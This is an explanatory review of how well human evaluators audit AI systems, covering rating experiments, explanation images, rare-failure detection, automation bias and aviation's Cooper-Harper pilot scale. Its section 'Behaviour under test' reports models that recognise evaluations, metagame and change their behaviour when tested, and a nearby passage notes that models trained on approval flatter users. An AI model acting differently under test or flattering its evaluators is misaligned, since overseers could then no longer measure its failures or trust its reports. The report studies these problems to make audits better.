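| Feature | Share of explanations mentioning it (Exp. 1) | Difference in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Person on the tracks | 13.7% | 19 to 32 points |
| Distance from the train | 15.2% | 13 to 26 points for hard-to-see misses, no significant effect for obvious ones |
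| Number of images affected | 14.9% | 11 points between two images and all ten |
| Danger | 7.3% | No separate estimate |

On position, the volunteers' reasons and scores agree, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of Nisbett and Wilson.

How often volunteers mentioned a factor is a poor guide to the size of its effect, however. They mentioned the number of affected images about as often as the distance from the train, yet they judged the AI no more harshly for a lapse of ten images than for a lapse of three. At most 36% of explanations mentioned position, which covers the categories "on tracks", "distance to tracks" and "distance to train". The low figure is only partly explained by the third of sequences that contained no error and so had no missed person to locate.

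The word "danger" is even more misleading, because someone who writes "the man was lying on the tracks" has presumably thought of the danger without naming it. An auditor who searched the comments for the word would find it in about one in fourteen and might conclude that the volunteers had followed the instruction not to assess danger. The share of comments mentioning danger also had a standard deviation between volunteers of 13.1 percentage points, almost twice the average, so a minority must have mentioned it often while most hardly did.

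Reasons can also change while ratings stay the same. In Experiment 1, the AI never highlighted an object by mistake, and volunteers credited it with correctly ignoring objects in only 2.5% of their explanations. The figure rose to 7.6% in Experiment 2 and 10.4% in Experiment 3, where false alarms occurred. But volunteers rated perfect detection at about 95 in all three experiments. Seeing false alarms apparently reminded them that correctly ignoring objects was worth mentioning, without making them value it more.

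Position was tied to the scene in these experiments, so Müller's study of AI explanations that did not fit the scene offers a cleaner comparison. Images with the wrong relation to the tracks lowered the rating by 22.9 points, 3.7 times as much as images with the wrong action, which lowered it by 6.2. The volunteers also gave reasons for their ratings. They mentioned the relation in 12.9% of trials, 2.9 times as often as the action, which they mentioned in 4.5%.

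In the same study, the volunteers' reasons referred to the explanation images more often than to the AI's verdict (87.7% of trials versus 74.4%), but their ratings differed more by whether they agreed with the verdict. Averaged over all conditions, ratings were about 41 points higher when the volunteer agreed with the verdict, while the difference between the best and worst explanation images was 31 points. The volunteers had just written a label for the images, which probably kept the images in mind.

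### Reasons that point to something

Many of the railway comments are useful whether or not the volunteers understood their own reasoning. About a fifth of the explanations in Experiment 1 referred to a particular image. An auditor can check a statement about the detector, such as "The AI lost her in image 5", by opening that image. Checking a statement about the evaluator, such as "I took off 20 points because the AI lost her", requires a test like Fiona's.

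Comments can also reveal standards that can't be inferred from a rating such as 95. A few of Müller's volunteers wrote that they had marked the AI down for highlighting people who were obviously safe, although the instructions gave them no reason to do so. Others praised it for highlighting tiny black dots in the distance that they could not yet recognise as people. They could not check these detections at that moment, so they might have given the same praise to a detector that highlighted every dark speck. A single such comment justifies a closer look, even though it can't show how common the attitude is.

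Auditors should be more careful with comments that give only a general verdict. In the study of explanation images, Müller noticed that volunteers often called good images just "good" or "fitting", but described what was wrong with bad ones. A count of comments would therefore give auditors much detail about a system's faults and almost none about its strengths. A form with questions about what the system got right, and where, would produce a better balance.

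### Do AI explanations help evaluators find flaws?

An explanation of an AI's decision is supposed to show which features of the input the decision depended on. Müller and Klausing describe two faults that it could reveal. An AI that *overfits* uses irrelevant features as well as relevant ones, while one that has learned a *shortcut* uses irrelevant features instead, perhaps because every dangerous scene in its training data came from the same place. Either kind of AI may fail when the surroundings change.

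In the experiment with the simulated danger classifier, described earlier, each of the 59 volunteers rated 128 decisions. When a feature varied across the five explanation images, it still matched the scene in two or three of them. Ratings rose when all five images kept a relevant feature of the scene (the person's distance from the tracks, direction or action), but did not fall when all five kept the background.

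When the images retained all three relevant features, repeating the background as well made no difference to the ratings, so the volunteers did not penalise signs of overfitting. When distance and direction varied but the action stayed the same, they gave higher ratings if the background repeated, even though that is close to the pattern a shortcut would produce. Müller and Klausing suggest that the volunteers may have wanted at least something to match. They also suggest, more charitably, that the volunteers may have read the images as they would another person's explanation, because people often keep irrelevant details constant so that the important difference stands out.

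Even the five volunteers who preferred varied backgrounds by at least five points may not have understood the warning sign, because chance could explain their preference. If a volunteer has no preference and the ratings vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between two averages of 64 ratings has a standard error of 20 × √(2/64), or 3.5 points. That difference will exceed five points in a given direction about 8% of the time, so we would expect it in four or five of 59 such volunteers. If the standard deviation was smaller, some of the five probably did prefer variation.

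The volunteers rated how well the AI had done its job, but nobody asked them whether it was relying on the background. This is an important gap, because someone could notice the repeated scenery and still give a high score for a correct verdict. An auditor would do better to ask which features the AI seems to use, and whether it would reach the same verdict at another station. But the backgrounds in the experiment repeated exactly, and Müller and Klausing point out that a real fault would be harder to spot, for instance if all the images came from rural areas or showed sunny weather.

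Müller's earlier study, which used real variety in the images, shows a related difficulty. One set of explanation images kept the person's relation to the tracks but varied the action, as if the AI had understood that being on the tracks is dangerous whether a person walks or stands. Another set showed the same wrong action every time, as if the AI had mistaken walking for standing. Volunteers rated the two AIs about equally, at 54.8 and 56.6, although Müller had expected them to prefer the first. In their written reasons, they often complained that the images matched the scene too loosely, but never that they matched it too precisely.

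Agreement with the AI's verdict could also raise the rating of an absurd explanation. Some explanatory images matched the scene only in a surface feature, such as a hood or a blue jacket. When volunteers agreed with the AI that a scene was "not dangerous", they still rated these images 50.5. When they disagreed with that verdict, they rated even closely fitting images only 33.1. Using one slider for both the verdict and the explanation lets a lucky guess hide bad reasoning that the explanation was meant to expose. Separate questions would at least show the auditor which of the two an evaluator approved of.

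Other research is more encouraging, at least for simple flaws. Müller and Klausing cite four studies from 2021 to 2023 as evidence that similar explanations can help people detect an AI's biases. These studies typically involved features that are easy to isolate, such as a watermark on a medical scan. Once an explanation singles out the watermark, almost anyone can see that it has nothing to do with the disease. An explanation can't single out a person's distance from the tracks in the same way, and people can notice a repeated background only by comparing several images.

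One of the four, by Adebayo and colleagues (2022), has a much less encouraging title, *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*. An evaluator who already suspects watermarks can look for them, but the word "unknown" matters for auditors, who often want explanations because nobody knows what the system has learned to rely on.

### Popular explanations and useful ones

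Evaluators' opinions are an unreliable way to choose between types of explanation. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this with a simulated AI that judged whether a meal's fat content was above a certain percentage. The AI was wrong on 6 of 24 pictures. One type of explanation listed the ingredients the AI had supposedly recognised, and the other showed four meals it considered similar. Either could expose an error. One list named avocado and bacon when the plate held beets and apples, and one set of similar meals showed that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

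In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer, and they preferred and trusted explanations that showed similar meals more than those that gave lists. In the second, people judged the fat content themselves with the AI's help, and they preferred and trusted the lists more, but they recognised the AI's errors better with the similar meals. Anyone who chose the explanation that users of the system liked best would therefore have chosen the one with which they missed more errors.

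These participants were closer to operators than to evaluators, and an auditor who has time to study each explanation may do better. Still, the experiment undermines a common kind of evidence, questionnaires in which people say an explanation was clear and helped them understand the system. Buçinca and colleagues also cite a more alarming result by Lakkaraju and Bastani. People trusted the same biased model almost ten times as much when they saw misleading explanations as when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias. An auditor who receives explanations from the developer should therefore ask how they were produced and check that they describe the system correctly.

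Explanations have to be checked against the system's behaviour. If the explanation images all show the same shunting yard, the auditor has reason to suspect that the classifier relies on the yard, and can test this by placing the same person at the same distance from the tracks in front of twenty other backgrounds. If the verdict changes, the flaw is real, whatever the evaluators thought of the explanation. If it doesn't, the classifier probably doesn't rely on that particular shortcut, but it may still rely on weather, clothing or any other feature that stayed the same. Explanations can suggest where to look next, as can an evaluator's remark that the AI seems to struggle at dusk, but neither can show that no flaws remain.

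## Can human evaluators catch rare failures and convincing errors?

An auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on one shunting yard can test this with a few dozen images. A failure that nobody suspects and that occurs once in thousands of uses is much harder to find. Evaluators have to review many outputs and notice the bad ones, and they are worst at this when the bad ones are rare or look just like good ones.

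### Sensitivity and threshold

*Signal detection theory* describes how people make yes-or-no judgements from uncertain evidence. Each output seems more or less suspicious to the evaluator. Faulty outputs seem more suspicious on average, but some correct outputs seem more suspicious than some faulty ones. The evaluator therefore needs a threshold, and flags any output that seems more suspicious than that.

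*Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion that faulty and sound outputs arouse, in standard deviations. Researchers calculate it from the share of faulty outputs that the evaluator flags (the hit rate) and the share of sound ones (the false-alarm rate):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Medical studies confusingly use "sensitivity" to mean the hit rate, which also depends on the threshold.

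Suppose an evaluator's suspicion averages 0 for sound outputs and 2 for faulty ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, so that d′ is 2. If the evaluator flags every output whose suspicion is above a threshold of 1, they miss 16% of the faults and wrongly flag 16% of the sound outputs. Raising the threshold to 1.75 increases the missed faults to 40% and reduces the wrongly flagged sound outputs to 4%. The evaluator still distinguishes sound from faulty outputs equally well, but needs more evidence before flagging one.

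Rare faults give people a reason to raise the threshold. For someone who wants to be right as often as possible, the best threshold is:

threshold = d′/2 + ln(number of sound outputs per faulty one) / d′

When sound and faulty outputs are equally common, the threshold that minimises total errors is 1. With 99 sound outputs for every faulty one, it rises to 3.3, and the evaluator misses 90% of the faults. Even so, the evaluator is wrong about only 1% of all outputs, compared with 16% at a threshold of 1. The higher threshold is sensible if all errors count equally, but terrible for a safety audit. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold returns to 1.

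### People miss more when there is less to find

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues used an artificial baggage-screening task to test whether people miss targets more often when they are rare. Volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

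People miss more targets when targets are rare, mostly because they raise their threshold for reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds were about 1.8 standard deviations higher, but d′, which measures how well they distinguish targets from non-targets, did not change significantly. Smaller studies reported bigger shifts in threshold, so the average may be too high. The shift was not significantly smaller among radiologists and security officers than among novices.

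The effect also occurs in hospitals. North American breast screening finds only three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed a much larger share of these cancers than six of them did when they later read all 100 cases in one session. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. It doesn't give a comparison rate for screeners when targets are more common, so it's unclear how much of the 95% is due to rarity.

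People also search less thoroughly when they expect to find nothing. As targets become rarer, searchers look at fewer objects in each image and decide faster that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

Long sessions may make this worse because of the *vigilance decrement*, the decline in people's performance as they keep watching for something. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) illustrates its effect with a person who notices 80% of hazards when rested and 50% on a night shift, but these figures are assumed, not measured. The classic vigilance experiments also used signals that quickly disappeared, whereas a mammogram or a chatbot's reply stays on the screen until the evaluator moves on. An auditor can check for this decrement by comparing evaluators' hit rates early and late in a session.

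Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold rose more when people learned after every case whether they had been right, probably because they were constantly reminded that nothing was there. In some experiments where people sorted items into categories without feedback, the threshold fell instead, and people began to include milder examples of a category as examples became rarer. Evaluators of chatbot replies usually get no feedback, so after hundreds of harmless replies they might start flagging trivial faults as dangerous, and the fault count could stay level even as the system improved.

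Evaluators can still miss rare failures when they get no feedback. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal ones. In the main part, the students got no feedback but knew what proportion of the cells was cancerous. When that proportion was 10%, they missed 51% of the cancerous cells. An auditor who tells evaluators that failures are expected to be very rare may therefore cause them to miss failures.

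Majority votes among seven students did even worse than individuals in this condition. If each evaluator has a 40% chance of catching a given failure and they judge independently, a majority vote of three catches it 35% of the time and a majority vote of seven only 29%. Majority voting helps only when the typical evaluator is more likely to be right than wrong. Reviewing every output that at least one of three evaluators flags would catch 78% of these failures. But if each evaluator wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs, the three together will flag 14% of them.

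### How many clean cases are enough?

Even perfect evaluators need a very large sample to show that failures are rare. If a system fails at a rate of *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen outputs contain no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, an auditor needs this chance to be at most 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3 / *p*

To be 95% confident that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, an auditor needs to review about 30,000 cases and find no failures. If the auditor finds one, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 6,300.

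These figures assume that evaluators notice every failure. If they catch only half, each case has half the chance of revealing one, so the auditor needs 60,000 clean cases. In general, the required number is 3 / (*p* × hit rate). At one minute per case, 60,000 cases would take one evaluator 1,000 hours, or 25 weeks at 40 hours a week.

The auditor must also know the evaluators' hit rate when failures are as rare as the real ones. In Wolfe's experiment, participants found 93% of targets when half the bags contained one, which would suggest a sample of about 32,000. They found 70% when 1% of the bags contained one, which would require a sample of about 43,000. The hit rate could be even lower for failures that occur at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

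The calculation also treats the cases as independent random draws from the situations in which people will use the system. Thirty thousand images from one sunny afternoon at one station provide far less evidence than the same number from many places and seasons.

Looking harder for rare faults creates false alarms. Suppose 1 output in 1,000 is faulty, and evaluators catch 90% of faulty outputs and correctly pass 95% of sound ones. Out of 100,000 outputs, 100 are faulty, and evaluators flag 90 of them. They also flag 5% of the 99,900 sound outputs, which is 4,995. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged outputs, or 1.8%, are faulty.

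A second evaluator with the same accuracy could check the flagged outputs. If the two make independent errors, 81 real faults and about 250 false alarms will remain, so about a quarter of the remaining flags will be real. But the second evaluator will also reject nine real faults, and probably more in practice, because 98% of the flags they check are false and they are again searching for something rare.

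People who see one case at a time may not notice how often a system fails. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a commercial model that hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false and it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Clinicians had been receiving the alerts in their daily work without these error rates becoming known. An auditor would need to count errors across all cases, including those with no alert.

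### Seeing the AI's answer first

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Sánchez summarises an influential early experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Accuracy dropped much more among less experienced radiologists.

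The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in routine work. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than with real systems, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so the gap includes any help the right ones gave.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner comparison, using a commercial AI system. Nine radiologists examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, once with the AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless structure as an aneurysm. When using the AI, the radiologists had to look at its marks before the original images.

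| Experience | Dratsch: correct classifications with a right or wrong suggestion | Kim: harmless structures rated "certainly not" an aneurysm without the AI or with its false mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% → 19.8% | 63.3% → 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% → 24.8% | 60.0% → 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% → 45.5% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but Kim's result does not prove that specialists are immune. The study had only three readers at each level, and each rated only ten false marks. All the AI's errors were false alarms, which a specialist can check by looking closely at the marked spot.

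When an AI misses something, it leaves no mark for an evaluator to check. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median hit rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and had an unusually high number of AI errors, but it suggests that people treat the lack of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong. An evaluator who sees only a detector's highlights could easily miss a person the detector overlooked for the same reason.

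An AI's output may influence one of an evaluator's answers but not another. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study of breast imaging, gave trainee radiologists some wrong AI risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they classified correctly, they still followed the AI by changing what they recommended for the patient. An audit that asked only for the classification would have missed this influence.

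Warning people about AI errors may not protect them. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI literacy, worked through six cases with a language model's suggestions. Those whose suggestions contained serious errors in three cases reasoned less accurately than those whose suggestions contained none. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped somewhat.

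Most of these people were operators, using an AI to reach a diagnosis. Evaluators could be more suspicious because they know their job is to find the AI's mistakes. However, in another experiment in Sánchez's review, wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Seeing a colleague's verdict may influence evaluators in the same way.

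### Errors that read well

Even people assigned to check an AI's work miss many errors. In a study by Biro and colleagues (2025), physicians reviewed messages to patients that were presented as AI drafts and contained planted errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors and missed factual errors about as often as omissions.

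Professionals have also missed errors outside experiments. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes an appeal after a lawyer unknowingly cited non-existent court cases and the trial court relied on them in its order. Reviewers at leading conferences have missed invented references in papers. In both settings, someone could have found the error by looking up the source, but a well-formed citation presumably made that seem unnecessary.

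Looking up each statement in a text will not reveal an omission. A medical summary can contain only true statements and still reverse the meaning of the record by leaving one out. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a study in which 3.45% of AI-written clinical summaries had omissions. If evaluators caught 30% of these, roughly the share of planted errors that the physicians caught, they would report omissions in only about 1% of summaries.

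Fluent and confident wording probably makes people less likely to check an answer. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that trust grows with each satisfactory answer, while serious failures may be too rare to correct it. However, Sánchez points out that no study in that review directly tested whether fluent wording increases automation bias. An auditor could test this by having different evaluators rate the same wrong answer, worded hesitantly for some and confidently for others.

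A chatbot may also flatter users by agreeing with whatever they believe, and an evaluator who shares the belief has little reason to object. Müller's volunteers rated a simulated AI far higher when they agreed with its verdict. Training a model on human approval can make its errors harder for people to notice, because it rewards answers that seem right, whether or not they are.

### Behaviour under test

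Evaluators can judge only what a system does while they are testing it. Unlike a detector, a language model may recognise a test from an artificial name or an implausible request.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that advanced models are becoming harder to oversee. In 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. A Chinese news report on the research, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure.

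Models that consider whether they are being tested don't necessarily behave differently, but some do. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 risk report that its models sometimes recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Models can also behave worse in a test than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often engaged in "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test itself) and respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing them.

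A model may fail less often in tests than in real use, which weakens any estimate of its failure rate based on tests. If it fails once in 10,000 real conversations but only once in 100,000 tests, 30,000 tests will probably contain no failure, and more careful evaluators would not change that. A random sample of real conversations avoids the problem, but the auditor can get one only after people have started using the system.

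### Which countermeasures work?

The simplest protection against the AI's influence is for evaluators to record their own answer before they see the AI's. Kim and colleagues did not test this order, but when inexperienced radiologists in their study worked without the AI, they confidently dismissed 63.3% of the harmless structures. A first answer that they could not change would have preserved those judgements.

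It would also have recorded their mistakes. The same radiologists found 69% of the aneurysms alone and all of them with the AI. The auditor should therefore let evaluators give a second answer after seeing the AI's output, and keep both answers. When the two differ, someone can check whether the AI corrected the evaluator or misled them.

Evaluators can't write down the correct chatbot reply in advance, because many different replies could be correct. But before reading the reply, they can read the user's message and list what a safe reply must contain, such as a question about suicidal thoughts or a warning about a drug. Having this list should make omissions easier to notice. This is a reasonable extension of judging first, but it needs testing.

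People's tendency to miss rare targets has proved harder to counteract. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists many attempts that failed, including making people wait before answering, splitting the display in two and showing people which areas they had not yet looked at. Having two people search gave mixed results. Planting cases with known answers among the real ones helps, though in the paper's own experiments it helped mainly with targets that resembled the planted ones.

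People tend to miss targets more often when targets are rare, but researchers removed this effect by asking people to pick the item that most resembled a target, rather than asking whether a target was present. Evaluators in an audit could similarly choose the most worrying reply in every batch of 50. But the effect came back when other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the chosen item really was a target. The auditor would therefore need another way to check the selected replies, such as comparing them with a medical guideline.

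In signal detection theory, if the rarity of failures changes only the threshold at which evaluators call an output faulty, they still have the information to tell faulty outputs from sound ones, but a yes-or-no answer hides it. The auditor can instead ask them how likely each output is to be faulty and then choose the threshold.

Epping and colleagues tried this with 290 users of a medical image-labelling platform. One in five of the cells they had to label was cancerous. They also judged images that gave them feedback, of which half were cancerous for some users and one in five for the others. Users whose feedback images were half cancerous missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. Among the other users, combining yes-or-no answers from nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells, and averaging nine people's probabilities missed fewer. The researchers then corrected these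 users' probabilities with a formula:

ln(odds after correction) = α × ln(odds before correction) + β

The researchers estimated α and β from images with known answers. If α were 1.5 and β were 2, for example, an average probability of 30% would become 67%. Correcting each person's probabilities separately raised the individual miss rate to almost 60%. But when they also corrected the group's average, the miss rate fell to about 9%, with only about 3% false alarms.

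This is the most promising result for rare failures, but one in five is not very rare. An auditor would also need enough failures with known answers to estimate α and β. For a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses, most of those examples would have to be artificial, and the correction would work only if real failures are about as hard for evaluators to recognise as artificial ones.

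## How do aviation, radiology and driving use human ratings?

Aircraft engineers relied on human ratings long before anyone audited an AI system. *Cooper-Harper Experience Report for Spacecraft Handling Qualities Applications* (Bailey, Jackson and colleagues, 2009), a NASA review of good practice, quotes the US Army's first specification for an aircraft, from December 1907. The specification required a one-hour trial flight in which the pilot could steer "in all directions without difficulty", so somebody had to judge what counted as difficulty. Radiologists and developers of self-driving cars now use human judgement too, but the three fields differ greatly in what they check it against.

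### Three questions and a score from 1 to 10

Test pilots still use the rating scale that Cooper and Harper devised in *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities* (1969) to replace several confusing earlier ones. It measures how easily and precisely a pilot can fly a particular task. Instruments alone can't measure this, because a skilled pilot can often fly a bad aircraft as accurately as a good one by working much harder. Counting the pilot's control movements doesn't help either. Bailey and colleagues explain that when an aircraft responds late, pilots tend to make smaller inputs to avoid overcorrecting, so the count can suggest that handling has improved when it has got worse.

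The pilot answers up to three questions before choosing a number.

| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is the aircraft controllable? | Score 10 | Go to the next question |
| Can the pilot achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload? | Score 7, 8 or 9 | Go to the next question |
| Is the aircraft satisfactory without improvement? | Score 4, 5 or 6 | Score 1, 2 or 3 |

Within each group, the number depends mostly on *compensation*, the extra effort the pilot must make to make up for the aircraft's faults. A 4 means the pilot achieved the desired performance with moderate compensation. A 5 means the pilot achieved only adequate performance, with considerable compensation, and a 6 means that adequate performance took extensive compensation.

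"Desired" and "adequate" have no fixed meaning, so engineers must define them for each task. In one common task, the pilot approaches a runway from a few hundred feet to one side, then swerves into line at a height of 200 feet and lands. Bailey and colleagues give these standards:

| | Desired | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown point, measured from the runway threshold | 1,000 to 1,500 feet | 750 to 2,250 feet |
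| Distance from the centreline | Up to 10 feet | Up to 27 feet |
| Rate of descent at touchdown | Under 4 feet per second | Under 7 feet per second |
| Oscillations caused by the pilot's corrections | None | No limit stated |

Suppose a pilot touches down 1,800 feet past the threshold and 15 feet from the centreline, while descending at 5 feet per second. The aircraft was controllable, and the landing was adequate but not within all the desired limits. If the workload was tolerable but the pilot wants the handling improved, the score must be 4, 5 or 6. A 4 requires desired performance, so the pilot chooses between 5 and 6 according to the effort involved. Even a landing inside all the desired limits might not score well if the pilot had to work too hard to achieve it.

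### What surrounds the score

Bailey and colleagues complain that the scale became famous while many people forgot the instructions for using it. Even the back of the original card, which defined terms such as "workload", dropped out of circulation. They consider the number only shorthand for the pilot's comments, which are the real data.

Cooper and Harper's instructions begin with the task and tell the pilot to rate only what was flown, without adjusting for how likely that situation is or how the aircraft might behave in others. Engineers consider those questions afterwards. This separates how well a system performed from how much its failures would matter, two judgements that the volunteers in Müller's railway experiments mixed.

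The evaluation pilots should represent the people who will fly the aircraft. Before the test, they practise the task and try good, bad and middling aircraft, so that they have all seen the range of the scale. One experienced pilot helps the engineers design the test and then takes no part in the formal ratings. The same engineers should brief every evaluation pilot, so that the definitions stay the same.

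The evaluations are *blind*, meaning the pilots don't know the engineering details of the version they are flying until the ratings are complete. If they knew that the engineers had just changed the control software, they might look for an improvement. The engineers also repeat 10% to 20% of the evaluations, without telling the pilots which ones, to check consistency and detect learning.

For each version, the pilot typically makes one practice run and two runs that count, and can ask for a third if those two differed. A comment card lists the points to cover, such as unwanted motion or difficulty aiming. The engineers record where the aircraft went and tell the pilot how the run compared with the standards. If the pilot reports poor control but the flight data show a precise landing, the engineers can use the comments to find out whether the pilot achieved it only by concentrating very hard.

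These precautions don't require a large panel. Bailey and colleagues cite a 1963 experiment that compared a few pilots who had more time with a larger group who had less. The ratings from both groups had the same central tendency, but the smaller group gave much better comments. A US military handbook recommends three to six pilots for each test condition.

Strict procedures can also hide faults. In the landing task, a pilot who lines up gently may never provoke an oscillation that a sharper turn would expose. Bailey and colleagues therefore recommend that pilots try various techniques while engineers are looking for problems, even though this makes their ratings vary. They recommend that all pilots fly the task the same way only later, when engineers verify the design. An auditor who standardised every conversation with a chatbot from the start would get consistent ratings but miss some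 of its worst behaviour.

Good procedures did not remove every disagreement. In one flight programme, pilots tested aircraft that rolled very abruptly. They could achieve the desired performance by moving the controls smoothly and deliberately, yet some gave a 4 and others a 7. On the scale, a 7 means that the pilot cannot achieve even adequate performance, so the pilots who gave a 7 had overridden the scale's questions to express how serious they thought the fault was. Bailey and colleagues consider both ratings informative because the pilots' comments described the same behaviour. The pilots disagreed about whether the fault justified an improvement or required one, much as the psychiatrists disagreed about chatbots that omit a disclaimer.

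### From ratings to approval

The score an aircraft needs depends on how likely the situation is. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses three categories, "satisfactory", "adequate" and "controllable", which roughly follow the three questions. According to Bailey and colleagues, engineers estimate the probability of a failure in the flight controls, the probability of being in a given part of the *flight envelope* (the aircraft's range of speeds and manoeuvres), and the probability of a given level of turbulence. They multiply the three and ignore combinations with a probability of one in a billion per flight hour or less. For flight in the normal part of the envelope, the minimum requirements include:

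| Probability of the failure and flight condition together | Light turbulence | Moderate turbulence |
|---|---|---|
| Probable: more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour | Satisfactory | Adequate |
| Improbable: less than that | Adequate | Controllable |

(Bailey and colleagues print the inequality signs for "probable" and "improbable" the wrong way round, but their summary of the requirements makes the intended meaning clear.)

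For example, a failure that happens once in a million flight hours is improbable, so the handling only has to be adequate in light turbulence. Moderate turbulence has an assumed probability of 1 in 100, which makes the combined probability 1 in 100 million. That is still high enough to require an evaluation, but the aircraft only has to remain controllable. An AI audit could likewise set stricter limits for common situations than for rare ones, if someone can estimate the probabilities.

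The FAA certifies an aircraft based only on whether it complies with the rules, one of which is that flying it must not require exceptional skill. A rating of 2 or 8 doesn't directly show whether the aircraft complies. *Development and Evaluation of Mission Task Elements for Certification of Aircraft* (Hoffler, Duerksen and colleagues, 2023), an FAA-sponsored study of aircraft with new types of electronic controls, notes that FAA guidance equates "satisfactory" with ratings of 1 to 3. But the guidance also warns against using the ratings unless the FAA has written a special condition that calls for them.

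Hoffler and colleagues tried to adapt the scale for this purpose but disagreed about whether the result was useful. One of them, who had extensive experience of applying for FAA certification, thought it would add delay and cost without helping the decision. Another, with a military background, wanted civil regulators to use the ratings as the armed forces do. The team could not test the method because of pandemic restrictions, and did not conclude that the ratings help with certification.

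Hoffler and colleagues object mainly to averaging. They imagine four pilots testing an automatic acceleration in level flight. The aircraft stays within 50 feet of the right height for three of them, but suddenly drops 150 feet for the fourth. If the pilots discover that the controls had reached their limit, the aircraft should fail. If they discover that the aircraft had flown through the wake of a larger one, it may pass. The four results are the same in both cases, so averaging or voting could not distinguish them. Hoffler and colleagues want the pilots to discuss such results and reach a consensus on whether the aircraft complies.

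In *An Approach to Fly-by-Wire Handling Qualities Testing*, also an FAA-sponsored study, Jones, Shubert and colleagues (2026) propose using rated tasks as part of the proof that an aircraft complies. A scorecard would show the results next to supporting engineering data, such as how quickly the aircraft responds to a control input. They tried the tasks in a helicopter that lets engineers change its handling in flight. The FAA has not adopted the proposal as policy.

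### How far pilots' scores spread

In *Handling Qualities Rating Scale*, Turazza, Macedo and Bidinotto put experienced test pilots through emergencies in a moving Boeing 777 simulator. The pilots' ratings ranged from 2 to 9 on one task and from 2 to 7 on another, although on the second task a separate measure based on the aircraft's motion showed no sign of lost control for any pilot. Some of the spread may have come from the task descriptions, because the pilots interpreted at least one differently and used different techniques. Routine landings should produce less disagreement, because these were rare emergencies, some with deliberately delayed controls.

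Pilots also vary when they repeat a task. Scroggs, Dronfield and Smith (2023), in *Inter- and Intra- Pilot Rating Variability during Dynamic Interface Simulations*, compared ratings from many simulated helicopter landings on ships, some repeating the same wind conditions. Most of the standard deviations were between 0.2 and 0.8 on a 10-point scale. This variation is more significant than the scale suggests because pilots rarely gave a 1 or anything above 6, so they mostly used only five of the ten scores.

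A standard deviation of 0.8 matters near the boundary between ratings of 3 and 4, where an aircraft stops being satisfactory. If a pilot's ratings scatter normally around a true value of 3.0, about 27% of them fall above 3.5. Averaging three independent ratings would reduce this to about 14%. Scroggs and colleagues therefore recommend repeating each test condition often enough to give confidence in the result.

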